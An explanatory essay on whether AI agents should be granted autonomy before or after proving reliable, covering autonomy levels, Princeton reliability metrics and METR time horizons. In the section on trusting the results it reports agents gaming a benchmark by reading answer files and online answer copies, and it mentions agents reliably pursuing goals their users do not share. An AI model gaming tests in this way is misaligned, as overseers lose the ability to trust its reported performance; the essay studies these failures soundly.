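# Autonomy first or reliability first: the order in which AI agents are given independence and made dependable

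## What do autonomy and reliability mean, and what is the dispute about their order?

An AI agent is software that runs on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) and pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle routine office work. Anyone who deploys an agent must decide how much it may do without asking, and how dependable it must be before it gets that permission. Developers disagree about whether independence or dependability should come first. Some give an agent independence early and fix problems as they appear, while others withhold independence until the agent has proved dependable.

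Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that there is no agreed definition of an agent. Its working definition is any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages, which is broad enough to include a chatbot with one tool. The words "autonomous" and "reliable" are just as loose, so it helps to define them through a single example.

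An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks it against the shop's return policy, and then issues a refund through a payment tool, refuses, or passes the case to an employee.

### Capability and reliability

An agent's capability is what it can do at least some of the time. The refund agent has the capability to work out a partial refund on an order paid half by card and half by voucher if it gets the amount right even once in five attempts.

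Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent behaves, and how limited the harm is when it fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew these four parts from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers certify machines before use. They argue that the average success rate reported in ordinary tests hides most of these qualities. Suppose two refund agents each get nine cases in ten right, but one fails only on voucher orders while the other can fail on any order. The shop can avoid the first agent's failures by sending voucher orders to an employee, but it has no such remedy for the second.

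Rabanser and colleagues insist that reliability is independent of capability, so a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be very reliable at the tasks it suits. For example, an agent with limited capabilities is reliable if it refunds unopened goods under 30 dollars, gets those refunds right every time and forwards everything else.

An agent can also be reliable in this sense and have bad aims. The same researchers point out that it can be consistent, robust and well calibrated about its chances of success while pursuing goals its user does not share. For example, a refund agent that rejected every valid claim would be highly consistent.

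### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how far an agent decides and acts without a person's approval. The most detailed account, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), defines it as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching has little agency and a lot of autonomy. The shop can control the two separately. It can cap the payment tool at 50 dollars, which narrows the agent's authorised scope (the actions, data and systems it has permission to use), and it can decide whether anyone checks the payments below the cap.

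Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the role left for the user. They define the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. At a refund desk, that would be the customer. Customers shouldn't approve their own refunds, so the levels only make sense here if the shop's employee takes the user's place.

| Level and the person's role | Control that the developer must provide | The refund agent at this level |
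|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The person plans the work; the agent acts only on request or after approval | The employee handles the case and asks the agent to find the order or summarise the policy |
| 2. Collaborator | Either side can hand over control; both see the progress | The agent drafts the reply while the employee examines the photo of the kettle, and the employee can take over at any point |
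| 3. Consultant | Ways for the agent to draw out detailed feedback | The agent runs the case and asks how the shop usually treats damage in transit; the employee requests changes but does not take over |
| 4. Approver | Requests for approval of consequential actions, under conditions that the person can set | The agent settles cases by itself and stops for a click when a refund exceeds a limit |
| 5. Observer | An emergency off switch | The agent pays or refuses every claim; the employee can read the log or shut the agent down |

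The middle levels are the easiest to confuse. In the paper's worked example, an agent researches the economic impact of generative AI for a user who wants a report. At level 3, the agent might ask the user what the report should achieve. At level 4, it has already picked a format and asks the user only for a yes or no, so the user is still involved but has much less say.

Neighbouring levels also do not always differ much in risk. Feng and colleagues judge that a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. They worry that bored approvers will grant requests without checking them. An employee who clicks "approve" on four hundred refunds a day is probably closer to an observer than the term "approver" implies.

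Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They hold the model, the tools, the computer and the user's request fixed, and describe five different agents made from those same parts. At level 1 the user does the searching and the agent suggests queries, while at level 5 the agent delivers a finished report with its own data analysis and figures. If the same parts can make all five agents, capability cannot determine the level of autonomy. A capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a rather weak one can run alone on simple, well-bounded tasks.

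That seems right as a claim about what developers can choose, but autonomy is harder to separate from capability once someone tries to measure it. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a tester runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help and rates it at level 5 if it reaches a chosen success threshold. If it falls short, the tester adds approvals, then consultation, and so on down the levels until the agent passes. The result is the least help with which the agent succeeds, which is useful for the shop to know but depends on how capable the agent is. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, instead score the orchestration code that governs the agent, without running the agent. Code inspection is cheaper and safer, though Feng and colleagues object that it misses how the agent and its user interact in practice.

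Usage data give some support to separating autonomy from capability. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which is hard to explain if capability alone sets autonomy, since each release should then have produced a jump. Anthropic concludes that people grant models less latitude than the models could handle. But working time is a rough proxy for autonomy, since a better model may finish the same job sooner, and Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in finding that customers could delegate more to them.

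### Four refund agents

The shop chooses the agent's autonomy and the agent's behaviour determines its reliability, so any level of one can occur with any level of the other. Autonomy is low if the agent only drafts refunds and every draft goes through human review, meaning that a person checks the proposed action before it takes effect. If the drafts are erratic, reliability is low too. The employee spends time correcting wrong amounts, but customers rarely see them. This can still be a good product. Rabanser and colleagues credit such review with the wide adoption of coding assistants whose reliability is imperfect. If the drafts are right month after month, reliability is high, and the shop is paying an employee for checks that find almost nothing.

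Without the employee, a dependable agent that pays refunds straight from the shop's account has high autonomy and high reliability, which is what the shop wanted when it bought the agent. An erratic agent in the same position has high autonomy and low reliability. It pays one customer twice and refuses another with an identical claim, and the shop finds out from a complaint or from its accountant. All four agents might have the same capability, in that each can work out any of the shop's refunds some of the time.

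Most people who build agents for such work eventually want a dependable agent that works alone, but they disagree about whether autonomy or reliability should come first. Putting autonomy first means that an erratic agent has access to the account for a while, whereas putting reliability first means that an employee spends a while approving drafts that hardly need approval.

### Two senses of "first"

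The dispute is unclear because "first" can refer to two orders. One is the order in which a programmer builds the software. The programmer can start with a model that acts freely and then restrict it, or start with fixed code and then let the model make some decisions. The other is the order in which a finished agent receives authority to act in the world.

In *Add Autonomy Last* (2025), Tom Bedor, a software engineering leader, calls the two approaches to building "autonomy first" and "autonomy last". He counts all the major techniques for programming with language models as autonomy first. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets the model choose from a wide range of functions. Guardrails place light limits on the model. Prompt engineering is the search for wording that produces the desired behaviour, and context engineering controls which information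 reaches the model and when. In each case, Bedor says, the programmer starts with a maximally autonomous program and adjusts prompts, tools and context to narrow its behaviour until it is acceptable.

Bedor sees two problems with this as programs grow: behaviour changes too much when the programmer swaps one model for another, and the model gets confused, inventing data or misusing its tools. Programmers then tend to add more prompting, which he regards as a patch, because a sentence that helps one model may confuse the next. Autonomy last means putting as much of the logic as possible into ordinary code and giving the model only simple tasks inside it.

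Bedor's example is Elroy, a chat assistant with memory that he wrote. In the early design, the model had tools for creating and searching memories and chose when to use them. OpenAI's gpt-4 used them too little at first, but careful prompting fixed that. When he tried Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, the program created a memory on almost every message and searched its memories even for trivial replies. Bedor then changed the program so that code, not the model, decided when to use memory. The code searched the memories whenever a message arrived, added the relevant ones to the model's context, and created a new memory after a fixed number of messages. This made more of the program deterministic, and he found it easier to reason about.

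Elroy's developer calls his evidence "vibes", which is fair because it is one person's account of one program, with no measurements before or after. The account does support the narrow point that a decision written in code cannot change when the model does, but it doesn't show whether Elroy then remembered the right things.

Bedor has since returned some control over memory to the model. In *The design of AI memory systems* (2026), he still keeps recall automatic and outside the model's control, because models with a search tool use it either on almost every message or too sparingly. But the model's own tool calls now create most of the memories, and a background process merges duplicates. He does not present this as a change of principle, but he seems to have given the model discretion where its mistakes are easy to fix and withheld it from recall, where a mistake would affect a conversation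 in progress.

"Autonomy" here means how much is left to the model rather than to code, which is not how Feng and colleagues use the word. When Bedor moved the timing from the model into code, Elroy still ran with as little human involvement as before, so it stayed at the same level on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale.

The refund agent shows that the two orders can vary independently. A programmer could write code that checks the purchase date and computes the amount, and use the model only to read and sort complaints, or could give the model the return policy, the order database and the payment tool, and tighten the prompt each time it overpays. Either version could start paying customers on its first day or spend a year drafting refunds for an employee. Careful construction may well make early authority less dangerous, but it does not settle when to grant that authority.

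The wider dispute is about authority, and it has three named positions. Under autonomy-first, an agent is free to act on its own from the start, and its developers improve its reliability from what happens. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that runs organisations with AI agents in charge, holds a position close to this. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile in the directory of the start-up investor Y Combinator, includes the line "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." Under reliability-first, an agent must show reliable behaviour before it may act on its own. Rabanser and colleagues suggest one such rule, in which a company demands minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its trial environment. Staged autonomy widens an agent's independence in steps, each conditional on evidence from the step before. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which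 an outside body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and these could mark the steps.

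## How is an agent's reliability measured, and how reliable are agents now?

A company that keeps an agent in a trial environment until its consistency and safety reach a minimum needs to measure both. Published tests of agents mostly measure accuracy, the average success rate, instead. Testers run an agent once through a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks) and report the share it completed. The refund shop cannot tell from that share whether a second attempt at the same claim would end the same way.

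Suppose a shop's agent has an 80% chance of settling any given customer claim correctly, and its attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%. The chance that it succeeds all five times is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Researchers call these pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Pass@k measures capability and suits a programmer who can generate five solutions, test them and keep one that works. The shop pays each customer only once, so pass^k is closer to what it needs.

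An agent that fails on every voucher order and no others has equal pass@5 and pass^5. If voucher orders make up 20% of claims, its average success rate, pass@5 and pass^5 are all 80%.

A commercial test suggests that even the best models often fail at least once when they attempt the same task five times. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that the best of 18 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its maximum reasoning effort, succeeds in all five attempts on 52% of routine business tasks. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 does so on 36%. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI developers, so it gains from a result like this. But it never put the test cases online, so the models probably had not seen them in training.

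### A number for each dimension

Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a specified period and under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University decided against applying this definition to agents. An agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the web pages, tools and instructions that an agent will meet, and the software around it keeps changing. Until the field can support a formal definition, the group offers twelve measures as a working substitute, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

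**Consistency.** Testers run the agent several times on each task and record p, the share of runs that succeed. The outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². With five runs, a task that the agent solves four times scores 0.36, and one that it solves three times scores 0.04. A task that it always solves scores 1, and so does a task that it never solves. The group designed the score this way to measure consistency separately from capability, but the score is hard to interpret without the agent's accuracy.

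The formula has changed since the first version of the paper, after outside readers found a mistake. The old formula used an estimate of variance that is a quarter too large with five runs. Any task with mixed results therefore got a negative score, which the software raised to zero, so a task that failed one run in five scored the same as one that failed about half the time. The researchers used the old formula to calculate the 30% to 75% range for outcome consistency that they gave when they announced the preprint.

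Consistency also covers how an agent gets to its result. Rabanser and colleagues compare the kinds of action an agent takes across runs, their order, and the time and money each run uses. A coding agent might write its tests before the code on one run and after it on the next. Both runs may succeed, but the variation makes the agent harder to audit. The group suggests dropping this part of the score for creative work, where variety can be useful.

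**Robustness** is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. If the refund agent settles 80% of claims correctly in their original wording and 72% after someone rewords them, its prompt robustness is 0.9. The group computes the same ratio for faults, such as a tool that times out, and for changes in the environment, such as a database that starts writing dates differently. An agent with low accuracy still scores 1 if its accuracy doesn't drop under these changes.

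**Predictability** here means how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The group uses the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) over all tasks, then subtracts that average from 1. If an agent settles seven claims in ten correctly and reports 70% confidence on each, every success contributes 0.3² = 0.09 and every failure 0.7² = 0.49. The average is 0.21, so the agent scores 0.79. If it had instead reported 95% confidence on the seven successes and 30% on the three failures, it would score about 0.97.

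The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The agent that always reports 70% is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so the shop could budget for its errors but could not tell which claims to send to an employee.

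**Safety.** A language model reads the record of each task and looks for broken rules, such as a refund larger than the customer paid or access to an account without an identity check. The worst violation in a task gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its severity. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average weight in those tasks. An agent that breaks a rule mildly in 4 out of 100 tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99.

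The overall reliability score is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because serious harm is rare and an average would hide it. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have an excellent average. They would instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so that no decline in it is acceptable, whatever the other scores are.

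That seems right, but the argument also counts against their safety score, which is an average too. An agent with one severe violation in 100 tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, the same as the agent with four mild ones. The shop would do better to read the severe cases one by one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review that adopts the four dimensions, likewise warns that most agent failures are benign while a few are catastrophic. It adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory.

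### How the Princeton tests worked

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The group used 165 of them, and an agent passes only if its answer matches the correct one. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, the agent acts as a customer service representative for a simulated customer, changing bookings or issuing refunds according to a written policy. It passes only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The group kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

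Each agent attempted each task five times. The testers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever the model allowed it. Any remaining variation in those models had to come from other sources, such as rounding differences in the hardware or the load on the provider's servers.

To test robustness, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write five new versions of each task in the style of a hurried user. One version of a question about a capital city's population ended with "latest census pls". The researchers also renamed data fields, changed date formats, and gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout or server error. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o then judged safety.

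### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

The group's main finding is that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton University's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, has the full results. Its page on Google's models, *Provider*, lets readers compare successive models in the same product line.

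| Model and release date | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

Whether these gains in reliability are small depends on the measure, because the scores start high and have less room to rise. The least reliable of the 15 agents scores 0.69 even though it completes only one task in six. It may be fairer to compare how far each number is from perfect. On τ-bench, the Flash line's error rate fell by about half, from 41% to 19%, and so did its shortfall in reliability, from 0.28 to 0.14. On GAIA, reliability still lags by this measure. The Pro line's error rate fell by half, but its shortfall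 in reliability fell by less than a fifth.

Princeton University reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

### Results by dimension

Outcome consistency is still low. It ranges from 0.58 to 0.84 in Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the dashboard's page of GAIA results, where GPT-5.5 scores 0.60. With five runs per question, that score implies that GPT-5.5 gave both right and wrong answers on between 42% and 63% of the questions. Even 0.84 implies mixed results on at least a sixth of them. Four agents share that top score. Three of them answer more than two thirds of the questions correctly, but the fourth answers 13% correctly, the lowest share of any agent, and is consistent mainly because it nearly always fails.

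Reliability also depends heavily on the type of task. Princeton University's *Agent*, the dashboard's page on GPT-5.5, gives the model an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. Agents tend to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores 0.71 for its choice of actions and 0.53 for their sequence. It scores 0.61 for consistent use of resources, which means that costs, times and similar quantities typically vary between runs by about half their average.

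Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. This may be right, but outcome consistency is weak evidence for it, since a small model that fails every time also scores well. The order of actions is a better test because Princeton University's *Methodology* compares it only across successful runs. The two agents with the most consistent order of actions on GAIA answer only about a third of the questions correctly, which fits the explanation. However, the questions a weak agent gets right are probably the easy ones, which leave less room to vary.

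Most agents were robust to faults and changes of format, but the fault test may be milder than it sounds. In the code printed in the paper, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, before passing the fault on to the agent. If the experiments ran this way, agents encountered a fault on only about 2% of their calls.

Rewording the tasks hurt agents more. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on GAIA fell from 47% to about 32% when the questions were rewritten in a hurried user's style, which gives it a prompt robustness of 0.69. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88. Most recent models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, and the group thinks this is because the airline's tools leave few ways to act on a misreading. On GAIA, reading a question slightly differently can lead an agent to run an entirely different search.

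Calibration has improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's models, but discrimination often has not. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 that random guessing would give. The newer model's stated confidence is therefore closer to its overall success rate but less useful for identifying which answers are wrong. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues see some progress in discrimination among recent models, but when they used stated confidence to filter out failures, most models did no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to do it. A business that wants to send only doubtful claims to human review therefore can't rely on most of these agents to pick them out.

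Agents have improved most clearly at following rules. The safety score on τ-bench rose from 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.99 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund, the mistake the shop most needs to avoid.

Rabanser and colleagues also say that most violations are of low to moderate severity. That seems a little generous, because the violations of ten of the 15 agents have an average weight of 0.5 or more across both benchmarks, which is at least medium on the group's scale. The scale is also lenient. The group weights scores from 6 to 8 out of 10 as medium, although the instructions to the judge describe them as high severity and give the exposure of personal data as an example.

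### How far the results can be trusted

The group acknowledges that two benchmarks are a narrow sample of the work companies give to agents. The τ-bench part has only 26 tasks, so each one accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that rankings of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the choice of judge. Small differences between agents in the Princeton tables therefore probably mean little.

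The group also used only one scaffold per benchmark, meaning the software that connects a model to its tools. A fault in the scaffold can be mistaken for a fault in the agent. In an earlier version of the GAIA scaffold, a missing software component made agents fail on every task with an Excel file. Such failures would have raised the agents' scores under the consistency formula.

The same audit found several ways to cheat. The agents could reach a file containing the correct answers, some folder names revealed which benchmark they were taking, and some agents went straight to online copies of the answers. The group closed these loopholes before publishing its final results, so those figures are more trustworthy than the ones in the preprint.

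Another weakness is that the safety judge, GPT-4o, dates from 2024 and may miss violations in newer models' longer and more complex work. The group says it still needs to validate the safety measures against human judgement. Setting the temperature to zero may also overstate the agents' reliability, since a developer who wanted the highest accuracy might choose a setting that produces more variation. The tests cover only ordinary variation and accidental faults, not deliberate attempts to trick the agents, such as a dishonest customer might make.

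The choice of measures is partly subjective, but the researchers settled their list before running the experiments, so they could not pick measures that made progress look slow. The age of the models is a bigger problem for judging how reliable agents are now. The newest in the dashboard is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, and the group had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it published. The results are good evidence of a lag up to that point, but they cannot show whether later models have closed it.

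### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Someone who expects models to keep improving might think developers should work on capability and let reliability follow, with little need to measure it separately. A model that always succeeds is consistent by definition, and it can report full confidence without ever being wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for an agent with perfect accuracy, just as a classifier that never makes a mistake cannot make more mistakes about one group of people than another. But they think this has almost no practical importance, because current agents are far from perfect and researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve. Imperfect agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently. For example, two of the agents tested on GAIA each answer about a third of the questions correctly. One loses no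 accuracy when testers reword the questions or inject faults, while the other loses 27% of its accuracy to rewording and 38% to faults.

The consistency formula shows how close to perfect an agent must be before the objection holds. For an agent with accuracy a, average outcome consistency cannot fall below (2a − 1)², the value it takes when failures are spread evenly over all tasks. This minimum is only 0.36 at 80% accuracy, so accuracy at that level guarantees little consistency. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Capability therefore does bring this kind of consistency, but mostly over the last few percentage points of accuracy.

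Predictability depends on accuracy even more directly. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it would become more "predictable" just by failing less often. More than half of the overall reliability gain from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash on GAIA came from the predictability score, although discrimination got worse. The group's measures depend on capability more than it intends, and some of the modest reliability progress it reports is probably progress in capability.

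The reply about harder benchmarks also seems weaker for a deployer than for a researcher. A shop's refund claims, for example, do not get harder when a new benchmark is published. On narrow, unchanging work, an agent could get close enough to perfect for the objection to apply. The τ-bench results, where reliability rose along with accuracy, give this some support, but the GAIA results give it much less.

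However, an agent with high accuracy can still make severe errors, and it may be less accurate outside the test. An agent that fails on one claim in 1,000 might underpay that claim by a dollar or empty the account. An agent that handles 99% of neatly worded claims correctly may do worse on claims from hurried customers.

In *New Paper*, their own article about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent doing high-stakes work unsupervised would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before its reliability stopped being an issue. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that.

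They also admit that although reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, it may not be improving slowly. If the trend in their data continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect that to happen, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. This is plausible, but their data cannot test it because no agent in their tables has yet reached an overall score of 0.9.

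## How much reliability does unsupervised work require?

Nobody corrects an unsupervised agent halfway through a job, so even a low error rate can lead to a high chance of failure. The acceptable error rate depends on how long the job is and how serious a failure would be. Both sides of the dispute can use the same few calculations, and they mostly disagree about the assumptions.

### Compounding error

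If a job has n steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the common example of an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and so completes a 20-step job only 36% of the time. The refund agent needs about five steps per claim, so at the same rate it would settle 77% of claims correctly.

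A company that wants a 20-step job to succeed 99% of the time needs a success rate of 0.99^(1/20), or about 99.95%, on each step, which allows about one error in 2,000 steps.

Utkarsh Kanwat, an engineer who has built more than a dozen agent systems for companies, used this arithmetic in 2025 to argue against fully autonomous agents. According to Jacobs, in *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents*, Kanwat thinks production systems need at least 99.9% reliability, but 99% per step gives only 82% over 20 steps. He calls this "mathematical reality". The multiplication is correct, but its assumptions often don't hold for real agents.

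The formula pⁿ assumes, among other things, that errors are independent. Alenezi treats it as an upper bound because errors are often correlated in practice and one can set off others, but correlation seems to make the formula underestimate reliability. Suppose an agent averages 95% per step because it gets every step right on 95% of jobs and every step wrong on the rest. It then completes 95% of jobs, rather than the 36% the formula gives, because the errors are concentrated in fewer jobs. Errors that set off others don't lower the completion rate further, since the calculation already counts a job as failed at the first mistake. The formula does overestimate reliability if later steps are harder than those used to measure p, perhaps because the agent has more earlier work to keep track of.

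The formula also assumes that every error is final. If an agent notices and repairs 80% of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Some evidence suggests that agents have become better at this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research group that tests AI models, reviews several dozen failed runs and finds that newer models adapted to their mistakes much more often, while an older model tended to repeat failed actions.

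Checks between steps have a similar effect. Kanwat's own agent for managing software infrastructure divides its work into three to five steps. Each step can be verified separately and undone, and a person confirms it. Suppose a person checks a 20-step job after every fifth step, catches every error and sends the agent back to the previous check. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, every job eventually succeeds, after an average of about 26 steps including repeats, compared with about 56 if the only check is at the end. But this works only if the agent can undo its steps and a second attempt can turn out differently. An agent that misreads every voucher order will make the same mistake again, and a refund is hard to get back once the shop has paid it.

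### Time horizons and the half-life model

METR's tests can be used to check whether success falls with the length of a job as the formula predicts. The group records how long skilled professionals take to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people.

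The simplest explanation for the curve comes from Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon H is its half-life:

success rate on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/H)

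Under the model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, just as doubling n does in pⁿ. An agent with a 50% horizon of H reaches success rate q at a task length of H × ln q / ln 0.5. Its 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 of its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon about a seventh and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine divides the horizon by about ten. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of about 97 minutes, a 99% horizon of about four minutes and a 99.9% horizon of about 26 seconds.

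METR has measured both the 50% and the 80% horizon for many models. Ord's paper gives both for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays both for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives both for Claude Opus 4.5. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable, so the model's 50% horizon is best read as at least 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the same model at 4 hours on METR's 80% chart.

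| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at least 5 h 9 min | at most 0.25 |

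All four models have a shorter 80% horizon than a constant failure rate predicts, and Claude Opus 4.5's is less than a third of the predicted length. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. A company that looked only at the 50% horizon would have expected far more dependable work from the newer model than it got.

Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is roughly nine times that of Opus 4.5, so the stall did not last. The size of the jump is uncertain because the first three rows come from METR's original set of tasks and the last row comes from a larger set. When METR (2026) introduced the larger set, though, its new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old margins of error.

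### What the gap between 50% and 80% means

A short 80% horizon means that an agent fails surprisingly often on tasks much shorter than those it can sometimes complete. One possible reason is that agents are most likely to fail early in a task. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data by fitting a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter to Ord's model. A value of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a lower value means the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people.

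This persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted that agents do better on long tasks than he had predicted and worse on short ones. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, whose shape parameter is similar to other models' even though its gap is unusually wide.

But the same curve would appear if tasks of equal length differed in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The failure rate is constant within each task. Across both kinds, the agent's 50% horizon is 97 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The failure rate appears to fall with length only because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones.

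Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a METR-type curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated runs can help distinguish these cases. If the rate is constant, two runs of a task both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long. If the rate falls, the equivalent single task is more than twice as long, and if it rises, less than twice as long.

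For the five best models in METR's older data, Zhao finds that it is less than twice as long. This suggests that the failure rate rises within tasks, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion. The evidence is fragile, because in the newer data the result disappears for all ten of the best models when Zhao keeps only tasks that METR timed with human attempts. The result also rests on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, such as an equal mix of easy and hard tasks at every length. And a rising rate might only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

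However, differences between tasks clearly explain part of the gap. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate rarely means that the agent has an even chance on each task. A company that could identify in advance the tasks the agent always fails could keep the agent away from them, as with the voucher orders.

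### Horizons above 80%

Unsupervised work usually needs a success rate well above 80%, but METR publishes no horizon at that level. METR says a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the Mythos Preview chart, Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. This is a fair criticism of how people read the graph, though METR's 80% horizons partly address it.

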